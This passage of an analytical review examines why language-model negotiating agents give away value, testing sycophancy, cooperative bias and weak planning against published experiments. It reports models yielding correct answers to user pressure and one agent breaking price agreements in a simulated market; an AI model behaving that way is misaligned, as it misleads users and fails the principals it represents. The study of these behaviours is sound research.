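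Models may have learned to accommodate customers in particular, since much of their work resembles customer service. This narrower hypothesis could explain why some models bargain softly as sellers, and it fits the behaviour of Claude in the office shop and of the Qwen sellers. But sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, so models don't always bargain softly with customers. The opening move and the instructions can apparently outweigh any such habit.

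### Yielding too easily and judging badly

A model that often changes its mind isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the other person may be right. Basta and colleagues separate readiness to yield from the ability to tell good reasons from bad, using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. They challenged models on questions they had answered correctly and on questions they had answered incorrectly. Let *H* be the fraction of cases in which the model yields when the user is right, and *F* the fraction when the user is wrong. The two measures are:

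- Sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes about 1.04 and 95% becomes about 1.64. A higher *d*′ means better judgement. A negative *c* means that the model yields readily, and a positive *c* means that it resists. These invented examples show how the measures differ:

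| Model | Yields when user is right | Yields when user is wrong | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover | 95% | 85% | 0.61 | −1.34 |
| Stubborn | 15% | 5% | 0.61 | +1.34 |
| Good judge | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | +0.26 |

The model that yields easily and the stubborn model are equally bad at identifying when the user is right. Making the first model stubborn would cut its rate of yielding to bad arguments from 85% to 5%, but would not make it better at identifying when the user is right.

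In the experiment, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro had sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8 and bias near zero or positive. They gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations. Three small Ministral models gave one up in 53% to 81%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97%. These four models had sensitivities below 0.9 and negative bias throughout. Llama 3.3 70B yielded so often, whether the user was right or wrong, that its sensitivity and bias can't be measured reliably.

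Stronger wording made only Ministral 14B yield more, and it made both GPT-6 models yield less. But citing a textbook that the model couldn't check made five of the seven models readier to yield than plain disagreement did, and worsened the judgement of four. The equivalent in a negotiation might be a buyer who mentions a rival quote without showing it.

The sycophancy hypothesis predicts that a negotiating agent will concede readily, which means it has a low *c*. An agent that can't tell a bluff from a real limit has a different fault, a low *d*′. The best value of *c* depends on the stakes, because wrongly holding firm can be much worse than wrongly conceding.

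In the opening example, the free warranty costs the seller half its gain. If the buyer threatens to leave without it, conceding is worthwhile only when the chance that the threat is real is above one in two. A $250 price cut costs a sixth of the gain, so the threshold falls to one in six. A good negotiator might therefore seem too willing to concede on small demands while being much firmer on large ones. Researchers would need to compare an agent's bias with these thresholds before calling it sycophantic.

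### When yielding reflects uncertainty

Models may also yield because they don't know the answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, had seven models answer each question 50 or 100 times. They counted a model as certain if it always chose the same option. Then they suggested a different, wrong option and recorded how often the model switched. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when it was certain and 21.9% when it wasn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%.

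Guo and colleagues are right that ordinary measures overstate sycophancy by including switches that come from uncertainty, but the overstatement in this experiment is small. On medical diagnosis questions, the models switched 31.3% of the time on average, and 29.0% of the time when only questions on which they were certain are counted. The reduction on the other three sets of questions is also 2 to 3 percentage points.

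Yang and colleagues, who tested models on hard logic puzzles, found that uncertainty played a larger role. Models gave in to a wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't reliably solve, but in only 3.5% when they could. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hardest puzzles and never gave in on them. Reasoning helped less when there was no correct answer. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's personal choice about 90% of the time with or without reasoning.

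Negotiators are usually uncertain about how far the counterpart will go, so a seller who hears a buyer insist on $21,000 for the third time has learned something and may be right to concede. But this uncertainty can't explain Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results, because agents that knew the counterpart's exact limit got a smaller share than agents that didn't. In the car sale, too, informed Qwen and DeepSeek sellers did no better than uninformed ones.

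An agent may also be unsure what an offer is worth to its own principal. Comparing two contracts with ten terms each is much harder than comparing two prices, and an agent that can't tell which contract is better may go along with a confident counterpart. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote out their reasoning in the car sale and still did badly as sellers, but writing out their reasoning doesn't show that they valued each offer correctly. If the difficulty of valuing offers causes the concessions, agents should concede less when given a calculator that scores every offer.

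These experiments all test whether a model yields about the truth of a claim or the merit of a choice, whereas bargaining is about dividing value. For example, a model acting as the seller can believe everything a buyer says about wanting a warranty and still charge for it.

### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would put an agent against a scripted counterpart that always follows the same rules, and vary only how the counterpart communicates. Suppose the agent is selling the bare car at $21,500 and the buyer wants the warranty included at no extra cost. The buyer could make this request in four ways:

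- by submitting the terms on a form, without a message
- by stating the same terms in a plain sentence
- by adding that it is disappointed and expected better treatment
- by attaching a genuine quote from a rival dealer who includes the warranty

In the versions without a quote, the scripted buyer would act the same whether or not it sounded disappointed, so the seller could not use its tone to predict what it would do next. If the seller gives away the warranty more often when the buyer sounds disappointed, it is responding only to the words. In the version with the quote, the buyer would leave unless it got a better offer, so a good negotiator should concede more often. Comparing the versions would show whether the seller yields to any complaint or can recognise a good reason to concede.

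The experiment should also vary who appears to be speaking. Half the agents would receive the buyer's words as a user message. For the other half, the principal would forward the same words and ask for a reply. If the first group conceded more, that would support the idea that agents defer to whoever appears to be speaking to them. Researchers would repeat the whole test with the agent as the buyer and the script as the seller, mirroring the gains and losses.

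To link any effect to training, researchers would compare versions of one model from before and after preference training, much as Shapira and colleagues did with factual questions. The score should measure the value the agent gives up and gets back over the whole negotiation, because the faithful success metric would not capture a warranty given away for free if the deal stayed within the principal's limit.

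Sycophancy would be the likely cause if the model conceded the warranty for nothing more often when the other side expressed disappointment, whether it was buying or selling, and if preference training strengthened this effect. If the model, as seller, gave away the warranty just as often to a buyer who only filled in a form, weak planning or a bias towards cooperation would be a more likely cause.

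## Is it a general bias towards cooperation?

A model might also concede because it prefers outcomes that are good for both sides, whoever it is dealing with. Unlike sycophancy, which depends on having someone to please, this cooperative bias should make the model generous even when it exchanges no messages, chooses only numbers and will never meet the other player again. The model should also remain at least partly generous when told to be selfish, because a principal who asks for the best possible terms is giving much the same instruction.

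### What a cooperative agent would give away

"Cooperation" can mean caring about the other side's payoff, preferring equal splits, or preferring any agreement to none. These preferences lead to different concessions.

A weight *a* on the counterpart's gain expresses concern for the other side:

value of a deal = (1 − *a*) × own gain + *a* × counterpart's gain

A selfish agent has *a* = 0, and an agent with *a* = 0.5 counts both sides' gains equally. In the opening car example, a seller with *a* = 0.5 doesn't mind whether it sells the warranty or gives it away, because the price only moves money between the two parties. A seller with any lower *a* prefers more money, so it would charge for the warranty whenever it could. Only very strong concern for the buyer could therefore explain a free warranty.

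For a preference for equal splits, economists often use a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

value of a deal = own gain − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

They call α envy and β guilt. The table shows how three sellers would value each move from the bare car at $21,500, where both sides are 6 points above their reservation values. The generous seller adds the buyer's gain to its own. For the egalitarian seller, α and β are both 0.5.

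| Seller's move | Selfish seller | Generous seller | Egalitarian seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the warranty free | −3 | +5 | −8.5 |
| Adds the warranty for $1,000 more | +1 | +5 | −0.5 |
| Adds the warranty for $1,375 more | +2.5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Adds fast delivery free | −6 | −4 | −10 |
| Cuts the price by $750 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

The egalitarian seller dislikes giving gifts even more than the selfish one, because it starts level with the buyer and any gift puts it behind. It would give value away only when it was ahead. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sale, sellers finished behind buyers, and further behind when they knew the buyer's priorities, so a preference for equal splits poorly explains the sellers' behavior.

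A preference for agreement works like a fixed bonus for closing any deal. It makes the agent concede more to avoid failure, without changing which deal it likes best. A selfish seller lowers its expected value by giving the warranty away to raise the chance of a sale from 70% to 100%. For a seller with a bonus of 6 points for closing, the same concession raises the expected value from 8.4 points to 9. This seller would also accept a deal up to 6 points below its reservation value.

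### Dividing money without a conversation

The simplest test of generosity is the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that researchers treat it as a pure measure of concern for others because the recipient cannot punish a mean split. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing, so a generous offer may be purely selfish. For example, a proposer with $10 may expect the other player to accept $2 only 40% of the time but to always accept $5. Offering $2 would then earn the proposer $3.20 on average, while offering $5 would earn $5.

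*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) used the ultimatum game to compare language models with people. Six models from 2023 and early 2024 offered an average of 46% to 62% of the money. According to the introduction, models are generally more averse than people to being ahead and less averse to being behind, which looks like evidence that models are unusually generous.

The guilt figures don't support that reading. Ross and colleagues calculate guilt in their appendix as 1 minus the fraction of the money offered, so a proposer who gives away everything scores zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered 62%, therefore has less guilt (0.38) than GPT-4, which offered 46% (0.54). They are also more cautious in the results section than in the introduction, describing the models' guilt as generally similar to people's. The prompts also didn't ask the models to maximise their earnings, so even a truly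 generous offer would not have gone against a principal's wishes.

The finding about envy is more relevant to bargaining. As recipients, the models generally accepted lower offers than people do. A selfish player would do the same in a single round, since a little money is better than none. But in a longer negotiation, an agent that accepts so readily gives up the chance to get more by making a counteroffer.

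A later study, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), reports a similar pattern for Google's Gemma, with guilt of 0.542 and envy of 0.454. People usually show more envy than guilt. If the study used the same formulas as Ross and colleagues, Gemma offered about 46% of the money and accepted any offer above about 24%.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared how Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B behaved in one-off choices and in games of up to five rounds. The one-off choices came from 15 tests, many of them about dividing money. In the games, which included contributing to a shared fund and drawing on a shared resource, each model played against a scripted partner whose rule it knew. The researchers then estimated the weights that best predicted each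 model's choices. They allowed for short-sighted planning, repetition and random slips, so they were less likely to mistake an error for generosity.

In the one-off choices, all three models gave their partner's payoff about the same weight as their own (*a* ≈ 0.5). In the games, *a* was close to zero. The models weren't told what to value in either setting. So a model can look generous when it only has to pick an allocation, but play for itself when another player's moves matter, as they do in a negotiation. The estimated dislike of inequality was close to zero in both settings, which is further evidence against a preference for equal splits, at least in these models.

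### Does generosity survive an instruction to be selfish?

Abels and colleagues also gave the models personas with different priorities. Personas meant to ignore the partner's payoff produced an average *a* of 0.05 in the games and 0.01 in the one-off choices. Personas meant to care only about the partner's payoff produced 0.93 and 0.96. The models therefore largely followed instructions to be selfish, even in the tests where they were generous by default.

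Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, interpret their results differently. They used a public goods game with three players and ten rounds. In each round, a player either contributes 10 points to a pool or keeps them. The game multiplies the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divides it equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. At a multiplier of 2.0, each 10-point contribution returns 6.67 points to every player, so the contributor loses 3.33 and the other two gain 6.67 each.

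Each agent's prompt gave it a cooperative or selfish personality and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. With the selfish personality, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral Large about 1% and GPT-4o never. Huynh and colleagues conclude that training has given Claude a tendency to help others that instructions do not fully override.

A 2% contribution rate is too low to explain much conceding. It is especially low given that players sometimes had to give up very little to cooperate. At a multiplier of 2.9, a player who contributes loses a third of a point and gives the other two more than 19 points between them, so even an agent with *a* = 0.02 would contribute every time. If the 2% is an equally weighted average over the three multipliers, Claude contributed at most 6% of the time at the highest one.

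The remaining contributions may not have been generous either. All the games had ten rounds, so an agent could have contributed early hoping the others would follow. A single-round game would rule out this motive. The Claude results also average only eight runs, which vary widely, so the gap between 2% and zero may be due to chance.

### Making counteroffers but refusing to accept

Three experiments from 2026 gave negotiating agents a personality. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), pairs of agents with the same personality bargained over the price of consumer products. The disagreeable prompt described the agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic, and the agreeable prompt used the opposite adjectives. A milder disagreeable prompt described the agent as direct, independent-minded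 and sceptical of consensus. The table shows how often the agents reached agreement in 100 negotiations per condition.

| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Mildly worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved off their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the 95% for agents without a personality, but accepted an offer in only 1%. As a control, Keluskar and colleagues instructed other agents to keep making proposals and never accept. The GPT-4o agents given this instruction moved off their opening offer in 63% of runs. Telling agents never to accept therefore doesn't reproduce the disagreeable agents' behavior, and for GPT-4o the personality seems to mainly affect whether agents accept an offer.

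The other models fit that account less well. Disagreeable DeepSeek agents changed their opening offer in only 47% of runs, compared with 88% without a personality and 87% in the control, so the prompt also made them firmer in their offers. Disagreeable Claude agents changed theirs in 36% of runs, but those in the control never did, because they ended the talks on the first turn. The measure counts even a one-dollar change, so GPT-4o agents could have made much smaller concessions when disagreeable without affecting the 90% figure.

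Part of the effect comes from the hostile adjectives. With the milder wording, GPT-4o's agreement rate fell by 21 percentage points instead of 36. That drop is still large, so fairly ordinary instructions can change the willingness to accept.

Without an assigned personality, the agents failed to agree in 63% to 82% of negotiations, so these results don't show that models prefer agreement by default. An agreeable prompt nearly doubled the agreement rates of GPT-4o and Claude in this task. Those models therefore had plenty of room to become more agreeable, which is evidence against Keluskar and colleagues' suggestion that training has already made models about as agreeable as they can be. The researchers don't compare the prices of the deals, so we can't say whether the extra agreements were good for either principal.

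Agreement also depended heavily on persona in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026). Buyers with a cooperative persona reached a deal 98.6% of the time. Neutral buyers negotiating in English with a seller in no hurry reached one only 11.1% of the time and walked away from the other negotiations. An agent that preferred any agreement to none would be unlikely to walk away that often.

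*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) measured the size of concessions. A buyer with an assigned personality demanded a full refund from a seller who wanted a negative review removed. By the final turns, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10%. Disagreeable buyers never reached a deal. Agreeable buyers reached one in 20% of negotiations, so their concessions usually failed to secure a deal.

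Every buyer in the experiment had a personality, so the results can't show where a model's default lies between these extremes. The measure of concession covers only the refund, but the two sides also negotiated over the review and an apology. A buyer might accept less money in return for an apology. Every agreement rate Han and colleagues report is a multiple of 10%, which suggests small samples.

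Frequent agreement doesn't prove a cooperative bias either. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 96.2% of 160 pairs of agents reached a deal, after about six turns on average. Only one of the roughly 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient, and the average deal wasted 20.5% of the available joint value. The negotiations included one term on which both sides wanted the same thing, yet 76.6% of the deals missed it. Selfish and generous agents alike would have taken that gain, because it benefited both sides. The agents missed it because they failed to notice what the other side wanted, which no form of cooperative bias explains.

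### Refusing a loss

In Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, the agents firmly refused to sacrifice their principals' interests. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group, with instructions to get it the best payoff. One representative asked for a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. A single no vote gave every group a fallback payoff. These were the plans in one of the games:

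| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Remaining group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting representative voted no because the offer would have left its group 9 points worse off. Across 60 games with two offers each, representatives voted no on all 83 offers that would have made their group worse off, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed. In an earlier round of 60 games, representatives vetoed all 82 offers that would have hurt their group.

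This is strong evidence that the model has little concern for others. The offer would have left the voter's group 9 points worse off and given the other two groups 65 points in total. A voter with *a* = 0.13 would have approved it, as would one who valued agreement itself at more than 9 points.

But the test made it easy to say no. Voters saw their own group's payoff next to the fallback, so they didn't have to work out what the offer was worth. Ali had also chosen the model partly because it rejected losing offers. To qualify, a model had to get at least 23 of 24 practice decisions right and reject all six losing offers. A smaller model got 22 right, so it didn't take part.

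An agent that always refuses a loss can still give away most of a gain. If the offer in the example had been worth 43 points to the requesting group, its representative should have voted yes, because voting no would have given the group 42. The group would then have gained one point, even though its representative had asked for a plan worth 58. Because the rules allowed no counteroffer, we can't tell from the vote whether the representative would have bargained for more.

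The car seller faces the same problem over several turns. It starts 6 points above its reservation value and adds the warranty for free, which leaves it 3 points above. When the buyer also asks for free fast delivery, the seller refuses because the deal would fall 3 points below its reservation value. By then it has given away half its gain without ever accepting a loss. An agent that compares each deal only with no deal will behave like this even if it doesn't care about the buyer.

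The proposers in Ali's games also did badly without being generous. They offered a plan that helped all three groups in only 6 of 60 games, although choosing at random would have done so in about 30. In the example, the proposer chose a plan that would have given it 77 points, was vetoed and ended up with 41, when the other compromise would have given it 57. When Ali showed proposers how many groups would gain from each plan, they offered one that helped everyone in 31 games. They seem to have failed to anticipate the vote, which is a planning problem.

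In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, a majority vote was enough to pass a plan. Agents passed 15 of 24 offers in the games where the groups' interests conflicted, and all 15 left one group worse off. Two representatives were evidently willing to gain at the third's expense.

### Soft in one role and firm in the other

A general bias towards cooperation should lead a model to make concessions both as a buyer and as a seller. But in the car sale, Qwen3-235B made them only as a seller. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements in a simulated market, which a general bias doesn't predict either.

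When Ríos and colleagues paired six models with one another, only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to come out ahead as both buyer and seller. The researchers suspect that each model has its own estimate of the item's value. A model with a high estimate would hold out for more as a seller and overpay as a buyer, without being generous in either role.

These comparisons can't rule out a bias that all six models share. When price is the only term, two equally generous agents would split the surplus much as two equally selfish ones do. A game where agents can give away value without being asked is more revealing. In the chip game, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed trades that lost them money more often than people did, even without any conversation. This is some of the best evidence for a cooperative bias, although arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these trades. GPT-4o contributed nothing when given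 a selfish personality, which suggests that any such generosity is a default that clear instructions can remove.

In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery experiment, knowing the other side's limit hurt both buyers and sellers in all five models, which also fits a general bias towards cooperation. But the informed agents got less than half of the surplus, and an agent that wanted an equal split would have stopped conceding at half.

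In the car sale, DeepSeek-R1's results are closer than Qwen's to what we would expect if agents used what they knew to help the other side. When only one side knew the other's priorities, whether that was the buyer or the seller, its own average score fell slightly, while the other side's score and the joint total rose. But the seller's score rose by at most slightly more than one standard error, so it would take many more trials to distinguish this pattern from chance.

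## Can instructions or training make agents hold out for value?

Weak planning is the remaining explanation for uncompensated concessions. On this account, the agent knows what each side wants and means to get good terms, but it can't carry out a trade over several turns. In the opening example, the seller might add the warranty because the buyer wants it, intending to raise the price later, and never do so. With a plan, it would hold the warranty back until the buyer asked for it, name a price, and withdraw the offer if the buyer refused to pay.

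Which remedy should work depends on why the agent concedes. If it plans badly, help with structuring its trades should improve its results, even if its manner and motives stay the same. But if it concedes because it defers to its counterpart, it would give way again as soon as the counterpart objected, however good its plan was.

### A price that follows the first number

Apart from the concessions themselves, Cosentino and colleagues' main evidence for weak planning is that the final price in their car sale's 123 sedan trials followed the opening anchor rather than how much either side cared about price.

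Agents with a plan could use the price in two ways, but these agents seem to have used it in neither. The first is to trade it like any other term, so that a buyer who cared a lot about money would pay less and concede on the interior or the delivery date. Final prices would then follow the weights. The second is to use money to make up for concessions on other terms, as a seller does when it charges for the warranty. Prices would then be clearly higher when the seller had given up its preferred model or interior, but the difference was less than $1,000.

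The weak link between prices and weights may have a simpler cause. In the prompts that Cosentino and colleagues print, agents see their priorities as a list in three tiers, without the weights. A weight above 0.6 counts as critical and one above 0.3 as important, so an agent can't tell a weight of 0.35 from one of 0.55, however well it plans. It also can't work out that it would need another $18,400 to make up for losing its preferred sedan. The prompt template has an optional slot for information about utility, but the paper doesn't explain what, if anything, went into it.

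Anchoring isn't limited to bad planners, either. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Galinsky and Mussweiler in which first offers predicted the final price. o3 benefited from this by opening at three times its reservation price. The mistake of the agents in the car sale seems to have been choosing opening prices that didn't reflect their priorities. If the agents that cared most about price had opened most ambitiously, the weights would have predicted the final price too. But an agent makes that mistake when it first names a price, before it has any sequence of trades to track.

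Shah and colleagues also found that their models tended to settle near one end of the bargaining range. They conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they compared only small models, and the gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 in the price tournament suggests the opposite.

### Making agents write down a trade

Cosentino and colleagues tested the planning explanation by making agents fill in a template before every offer. The agent had to name a term to concede and explain why it would lose little by conceding it. It then had to name a term to demand in return and combine the two into a package of the form "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___". If no trade made sense on that turn, the agent could give the reason in one sentence. Both sides used the template, and the researchers ran 100 trials per condition with each model.

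These are the results when both sides knew each other's priorities. Scores and distances cover agreed deals only, and a shorter distance is better.

| Model and condition | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Distance to Pareto frontier | Distance to Nash solution | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no template | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 0.228 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, template | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 0.207 | 20% |
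| DeepSeek-R1, no template | 0.671 | 0.457 | 0.074 | 0.221 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1, template | 0.663 | 0.480 | 0.066 | 0.195 | 13% |

The template clearly didn't change the agents' bargaining much, but these figures are too imprecise to show whether it helped or hurt a little. If it had no effect, a change as large as the rise in failed negotiations with Qwen would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The change in Qwen's distance to the Pareto frontier is only about half a standard error.

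Informed sellers scored 0.023 higher with the template in both models, and their deals were closer to the Nash solution, as we would expect if the template helped sellers get something in return for some of their concessions. But the gain in each model is only about one standard error, and among uninformed Qwen agents the seller's score fell from 0.450 to 0.414. When failed negotiations count as zero, the score fell from 0.383 to 0.370 for informed Qwen sellers and rose from 0.407 to 0.418 for informed DeepSeek sellers, changes a principal would hardly notice.

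Cosentino and colleagues stress that the template did not improve efficiency, but an agent could learn to charge for every concession without getting any closer to the Pareto frontier, because a free warranty is as efficient as a paid one. A better test of whether the template worked than efficiency would be to compare prices, with and without the template, when the seller gave up its preferred model or interior. The researchers made this comparison for their first experiment but don't report it for this one.

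### Two plans that collide

An exchange from one trial illustrates what went wrong. On turn 11, the buyer planned to concede on the down payment to get a higher trade-in allowance, and it offered 15% down in exchange for a $7,000 allowance. On turn 12, the seller planned to include the accessories to bring the allowance back down, and it offered them with a $5,000 allowance.

Both agents followed the template, but the seller didn't respond to the trade the buyer proposed. It could have asked for a larger down payment in return for the $7,000, but instead it made a separate trade that cancelled the buyer's gain. The limits on each term make both packages look even worse. A seller can't accept a down payment below 15%, so if sellers prefer larger ones, the buyer's "concession" was the worst figure the seller could accept. Likewise, $5,000 is the lowest allowance a buyer can accept.

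The seller did ask for something in return for the accessories, so this was a deadlock rather than a one-sided concession. To break it, the agents needed to find out which of them cared more about the allowance. If the extra $2,000 mattered more to the buyer, the seller should have granted it and asked for more on another term. If it mattered more to the seller, the buyer should have dropped the demand and asked for something else.

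The rule that filled gaps in an offer with the other side's terms may have made this harder. The seller mentioned only the accessories and the allowance, so its offer would have kept the buyer's 15% down payment and removed the $7,000 that the buyer wanted in return. Agents could state a conditional trade in words, but the form could not record that one term depended on another, so the next reply could easily separate the two.

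If the agents had only been forgetting to ask for something in return, the template should have produced a clear improvement. It did not, so that version of the planning explanation is unlikely for these two models. Cosentino and colleagues go further and conclude that the agents cannot coordinate trades over several turns. That may be right, but the other explanations also fit. A deferential agent could fill in the template and then drop its demand when the counterpart refused. An agent that misjudges what terms are worth could fill it in with bad trades.

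Giving the template to both sides also makes the result harder to interpret. If it made sellers and buyers equally firm, the split could stay the same while more negotiations failed, which is roughly what happened with Qwen. Researchers could give the template only to the seller and see whether the seller's score rises. They could also give the agent a running record of what each side has conceded. This would help it remember what it is owed in return without telling it to be tougher.

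Other planning aids look more promising. Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mike Lewis and colleagues in which a dialogue agent bargained better when it simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing a reply. The planning software in Zhu and colleagues' *PieArena* also helped the weaker models catch up with the students, but only in joint gains. The agents may therefore not have got more in return for their concessions.

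### Strategic advice and a stubborn opponent

The informed agents in the car sale had instructions never to give things away for free, but they often did anyway. There was no comparison group without this instruction, so we can't tell whether it reduced their concessions.

In the workshop paper *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues varied how much strategic advice they gave to agents dividing a set of items that each side valued differently. They report that adding advice step by step reduced blatant mistakes. In the game with books, balls and a hat, for example, an agent would make a blatant mistake if it gave up both balls to keep a hat that was worth nothing to it. An agent can avoid such mistakes and still settle for much less than it could get, so this finding doesn't show that advice makes agents hold out.

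Smithline and colleagues also compared nine language-model variants with a trained agent and some simple rules. They modeled a game in which each principal chooses one of these agents to negotiate for it. They estimated how well each agent did against the others and looked for an equilibrium, a mix of agents from which no principal would gain by switching. o3-mini and GPT-4o best combined fairness with total value and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

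A poor result against a rigid opponent doesn't necessarily mean that an agent should have held out. Suppose two agents divide 10 points, with these invented payoffs:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two flexible agents | 5 | 5 |
| Tough agent, then flexible agent | 8 | 2 |
| Two tough agents | 0 | 0 |

A flexible agent that meets a tough one does better to accept 2 points than to be tough as well and get nothing. Because flexible agents accept, a principal gains by sending a tough agent when everyone else sends flexible ones. This gain disappears once 60% of agents are tough, when both kinds average 3.2 points. At that point, 36% of negotiations fail because two tough agents meet, and everyone does worse than if all the agents had been flexible.

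### Training small models to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues instead trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain over price in the same simulated market they used for their tournament. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate filtered records of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. In the second, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned from a score through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the models before training and after each stage, against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which was not used in training.

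| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's surplus share against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate against o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation raised both models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points, in both roles and against both opponents, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Neither opponent had taken part in the first stage, so the improvement carried over to new opponents. The 8B seller got a larger share from o3-mini (64.8%) than from GPT-4.1 (60.6%). The largest change came with the cheapest goods, where the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

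The agents' prompts already recommended ambitious openings and shrinking concessions, so these small models seem to have learned something from the examples that they had not learned from written advice. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which conceded so much as a seller in the car sale. A model can apparently bargain firmly over one price and still concede when it has ten terms to manage. That fits the planning explanation better than a general tendency to defer or to be generous, although the two experiments also used different instructions and rules.

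The principal's gain depends on the deal rate as well as the share of the surplus. Imitation raised both for the 8B buyer facing GPT-4.1. Its average gain (share multiplied by deal rate, so that failed negotiations count as zero) rose from 12.0% of the surplus to 28.5%. The 14B seller, however, became too firm against GPT-4.1. After training, its deal rate was 49.3%, and trained sellers' shares averaged between 51% and 68%, depending on the price of the goods, so its average gain was at most 34%, down from 38.3% before training.

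Reinforcement learning undid most of the change. The score for each negotiation was:

score = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the surplus share counts as zero if there is no deal. An agent loses consistency points if it accepts an offer worse than one it already rejected, or proposes terms worse than ones the other side already turned down. The model played each situation eight times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in the games that scored above the average of those eight.

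Bergemann and colleagues blame the scoring of failed negotiations. The model earns no surplus points whether it walks away or accepts a deal below the reservation price, so it has little reason to avoid bad deals. This could well explain why the 8B seller went back to selling at a loss when no acceptable deal existed. Against o3-mini, it did so 4.0% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

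It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in surplus share. Suppose an agent can take 20% of the surplus at once, or hold out and get 60% half the time and nothing otherwise. Holding out earns 30% on average, so the score rewards it over accepting. The second stage raised the 14B seller's average gain against GPT-4.1 to 39.8%, as intended. But the 8B buyer's average gain was 28.5% after imitation, and its share of the surplus had since fallen to 20.4%, so it could not have matched its earlier gain even by closing every deal.

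The other parts of the score may have discouraged the 8B buyer from holding out. An agent loses 0.25 points for contradicting itself if it rejects an offer and later accepts a worse one, a risk it avoids by accepting the first offer. In the example, holding out is ahead by only 0.1 points, so it scores worse on average if this happens in more than 40% of negotiations. The system also ended a negotiation with a score of zero if it exceeded the amount of text the model could process in training. The researchers designed this rule to have almost no direct effect on what the model learned, but a zero still lowers the group's average and makes shorter negotiations look better by comparison. They haven't tested whether the penalty or the zero scores discouraged the buyer from holding out.

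The proposed training changes are a penalty for deals below the reservation price, a wider range of training opponents, and training in stages that first teaches agents to respect their limits. The penalty should stop agents from selling at a loss. By itself, it wouldn't teach them to ask for more when an offer is already acceptable, which is when most uncompensated concessions happen.

### What firmness costs

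The 14B seller lost about half its deals by being firm. An agent can also lose deals through its manner, according to a GlobeNewswire announcement (2026) summarising *Advancing AI Negotiations*, a PNAS study led by Michelle Vaccaro. Entrants from more than 40 countries designed agents that negotiated with each other in over 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts with several terms.

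One entrant in a negotiation competition told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it often ended with no deal and struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value for itself and creating value for both sides, and its counterparts were satisfied. Across the competition, warm agents consistently did better than cold ones.

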